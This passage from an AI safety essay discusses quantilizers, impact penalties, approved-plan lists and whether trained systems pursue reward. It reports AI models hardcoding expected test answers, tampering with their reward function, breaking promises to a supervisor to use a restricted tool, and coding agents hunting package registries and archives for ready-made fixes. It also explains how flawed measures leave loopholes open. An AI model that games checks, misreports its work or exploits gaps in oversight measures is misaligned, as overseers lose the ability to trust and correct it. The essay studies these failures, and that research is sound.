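The same flawed penalty helps when the agent's search is weak but does harm when the search is strong, with the change at a q of about 0.006. Above that value, the agent draws mostly from common plans, and the penalty removes the most common harmful one. Below it, the agent draws almost entirely from the rare plans that the measure misses. The quantilizer's bound holds however the agent ranks its plans, so it holds even when the penalty is bad.

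The gain depends on which loopholes are common. Closing the ward makes up three-quarters of the loopholes' combined base probability, and the measure happens to catch it. If the base probabilities of closing the ward and hiring the contractor were swapped, the penalty would add only about 0.6 points at q = 0.25.

The result also depends on the penalty weight, λ. Below about 0.57, the penalty makes no difference to the quantilizer with q = 0.25. Above 1.5, hand-washing outranks sterilisers and the expected true value falls to 56, lower than it would be without a penalty. At λ = 10, doing nothing outranks both, and the value falls to 32.

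Even in the favourable case, some pressure remains. At q = 0.25 and λ = 1, the agent chooses a harmful plan 2% of the time, the same rate as the ordinary manager. But the agent falsifies records 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the manager. The overall rates match only because the agent never closes the ward.

Quantilizing also protects against a flawed measure while giving up little value if the measure is right. With the corrected measure, a maximiser buys sterilisers every time, for a true value of 75, while a quantilizer with q = 0.25 gets 73.8. With the flawed measure, the maximiser gets −500 and the quantilizer 69.8. If these were the only two possibilities, quantilizing would have the higher expected true value whenever the chance of a flawed measure exceeded about 0.2%.

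This insurance fails if both defences have the same weakness. In the hospital where a quarter of managers recode infections, the flawed penalty ranks recoding above every honest plan, and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 recodes every time. Such overlap seems likely, because people often take a shortcut when it changes little that others would notice, and a crude impact measure is also most likely to miss the harm from such shortcuts.

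A commenter beneath *Reframing Impact* suggested combining impact penalties with mild optimization by measuring how much more likely the AI makes any plan than it would have been without the AI. If an AI discards the less profitable half of the stock-trading policies that people might use, each remaining policy becomes twice as likely. The commenter counted this as one bit of optimization and thought it more than enough to get rich. On this scale, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 uses at most two bits. Because the measure is based on the probabilities of plans and not on their effects, it avoids a penalty's risk of leaving out some change in the world. It has the weaknesses of a quantilizer instead, including that it allows any loophole that people already use often.

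### Whether trained systems search for high scores

Both defences assume that something searches for plans with high scores. Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce an agent whose main goal is its own reward. In his example, designers press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the training doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. If the robot later worked out that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing, it would have a reason not to press it, because less trash would then end up in the can.

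In reply to the common claim that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as a tidy floor. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but did not produce people whose overriding aim is to spread them.

If Turner is right, there is less reason to fear impact penalties but also less reason to rely on their guarantees. An agent trained with a penalty might acquire careful habits and never look for gaps in the measure. But those habits might not carry over to new situations, and Christiano's cap on measured impact applies only to an agent that maximises the penalised score. This objection applies less to mild optimization when designers impose the limits from outside. For example, best-of-n sampling makes no reply more than n times as likely as it would be without the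 sampling, whatever goals the model has.

Turner's objection also does not address most known loopholes. If a model stumbles on a trick that earns reward, training strengthens the trick whether or not the model has any concept of reward. The search for loopholes then happens in the training process. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended ways to satisfy a task, which models often do, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code. When Anthropic tried to gradually lead a Claude model into modifying its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

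Still, Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than it seemed in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. One commenter on the essay described OpenAI's o3 as wanting, in some contexts, to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another saw little practical difference between that and pursuing reward itself, except when a system can overwrite the reward directly.

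Some systems do search for high scores. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites best-of-n sampling and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which looks ahead for moves with the best estimated chance of winning. One participant added that a simple training method can produce a system that adapts to get reward, even if the method does no planning. A network might learn to choose the left of two levers because only the left one gives a reward. If the designers stop training and swap the levers, the network keeps choosing left. But a network that remembers its recent rewards, trained in the same way on levers that sometimes swap, can learn during training to switch levers after a few failures, and can still do so once training stops.

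*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because a model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

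The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. A late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader described in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoints also sided with the grader more than the early ones did on neutral matters of coding style, while their preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little.

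The checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. But they show that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on what it thinks the grader wants, which is close to what Yudkowsky's first premise requires. If such a model were trained with an impact penalty, it might learn which changes the measure detects instead of learning to avoid large changes. It would also make a poor base distribution, because staying close to a reference model offers little protection if that model already breaks its promises in most cases.

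Models can also exploit loopholes without being reward-seekers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the study, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests and never reasons about reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that training a model on documents about reward hacking can also lead it to game its tasks, so a flawed reward need not be the cause. An impact penalty or a better score might not remove such a habit, and mild optimization would preserve it if the reference model already had it.

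### Permitting only approved plans

Yudkowsky recommended replacing the list of forbidden strategies with a set of approved ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explores how an AI might learn such a set, using the task of making a burrito. The AI learns from examples of good burritos and accepts only things very like them. A poisonous burrito can look identical to a safe one, so the AI has to compare the burritos themselves, not just its camera images of them. A conservative planner would likewise make a burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, instead of building nanomachines to assemble it.

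The attraction is that designers don't have to foresee every danger. In a passage that Christiano (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky hopes that showing the AI burritos that happen not to contain botulinum toxin would partly serve as a warning about the toxin. In the hospital, designers who approved only hand-washing and sterilisers would exclude all three loopholes and the delayed laboratory tests that their bans didn't cover. The AI could still search at full strength, and would buy sterilisers.

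A list of approved categories of plans moves the pressure inside those categories. "Buy new sterilisers" might include buying them from a supplier who also offers to make the infection records look better. If that version scores 76 and the honest purchase scores 75, a maximiser chooses the first. Designers can define the category more narrowly, but then they need more categories, and each boundary is another rule that a strong search can exploit. Judging plans by their similarity to approved ones has the same problem, because someone has to decide which similarities count.

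A list of permitted websites would have kept Poolside's coding agents off web archives and rival code hosts without anyone having to name those sites. But the list would probably have included package registries, because programmers need them to install ordinary software, and the agents also looked there for completed fixes.

Approval also limits what an agent can achieve. It suits routine work, where people know several good methods and can describe them precisely. If nobody has accomplished a task, there are no proven plans to approve. A planner that stays close to familiar methods would reject an unfamiliar drug whether it cured people or poisoned them.
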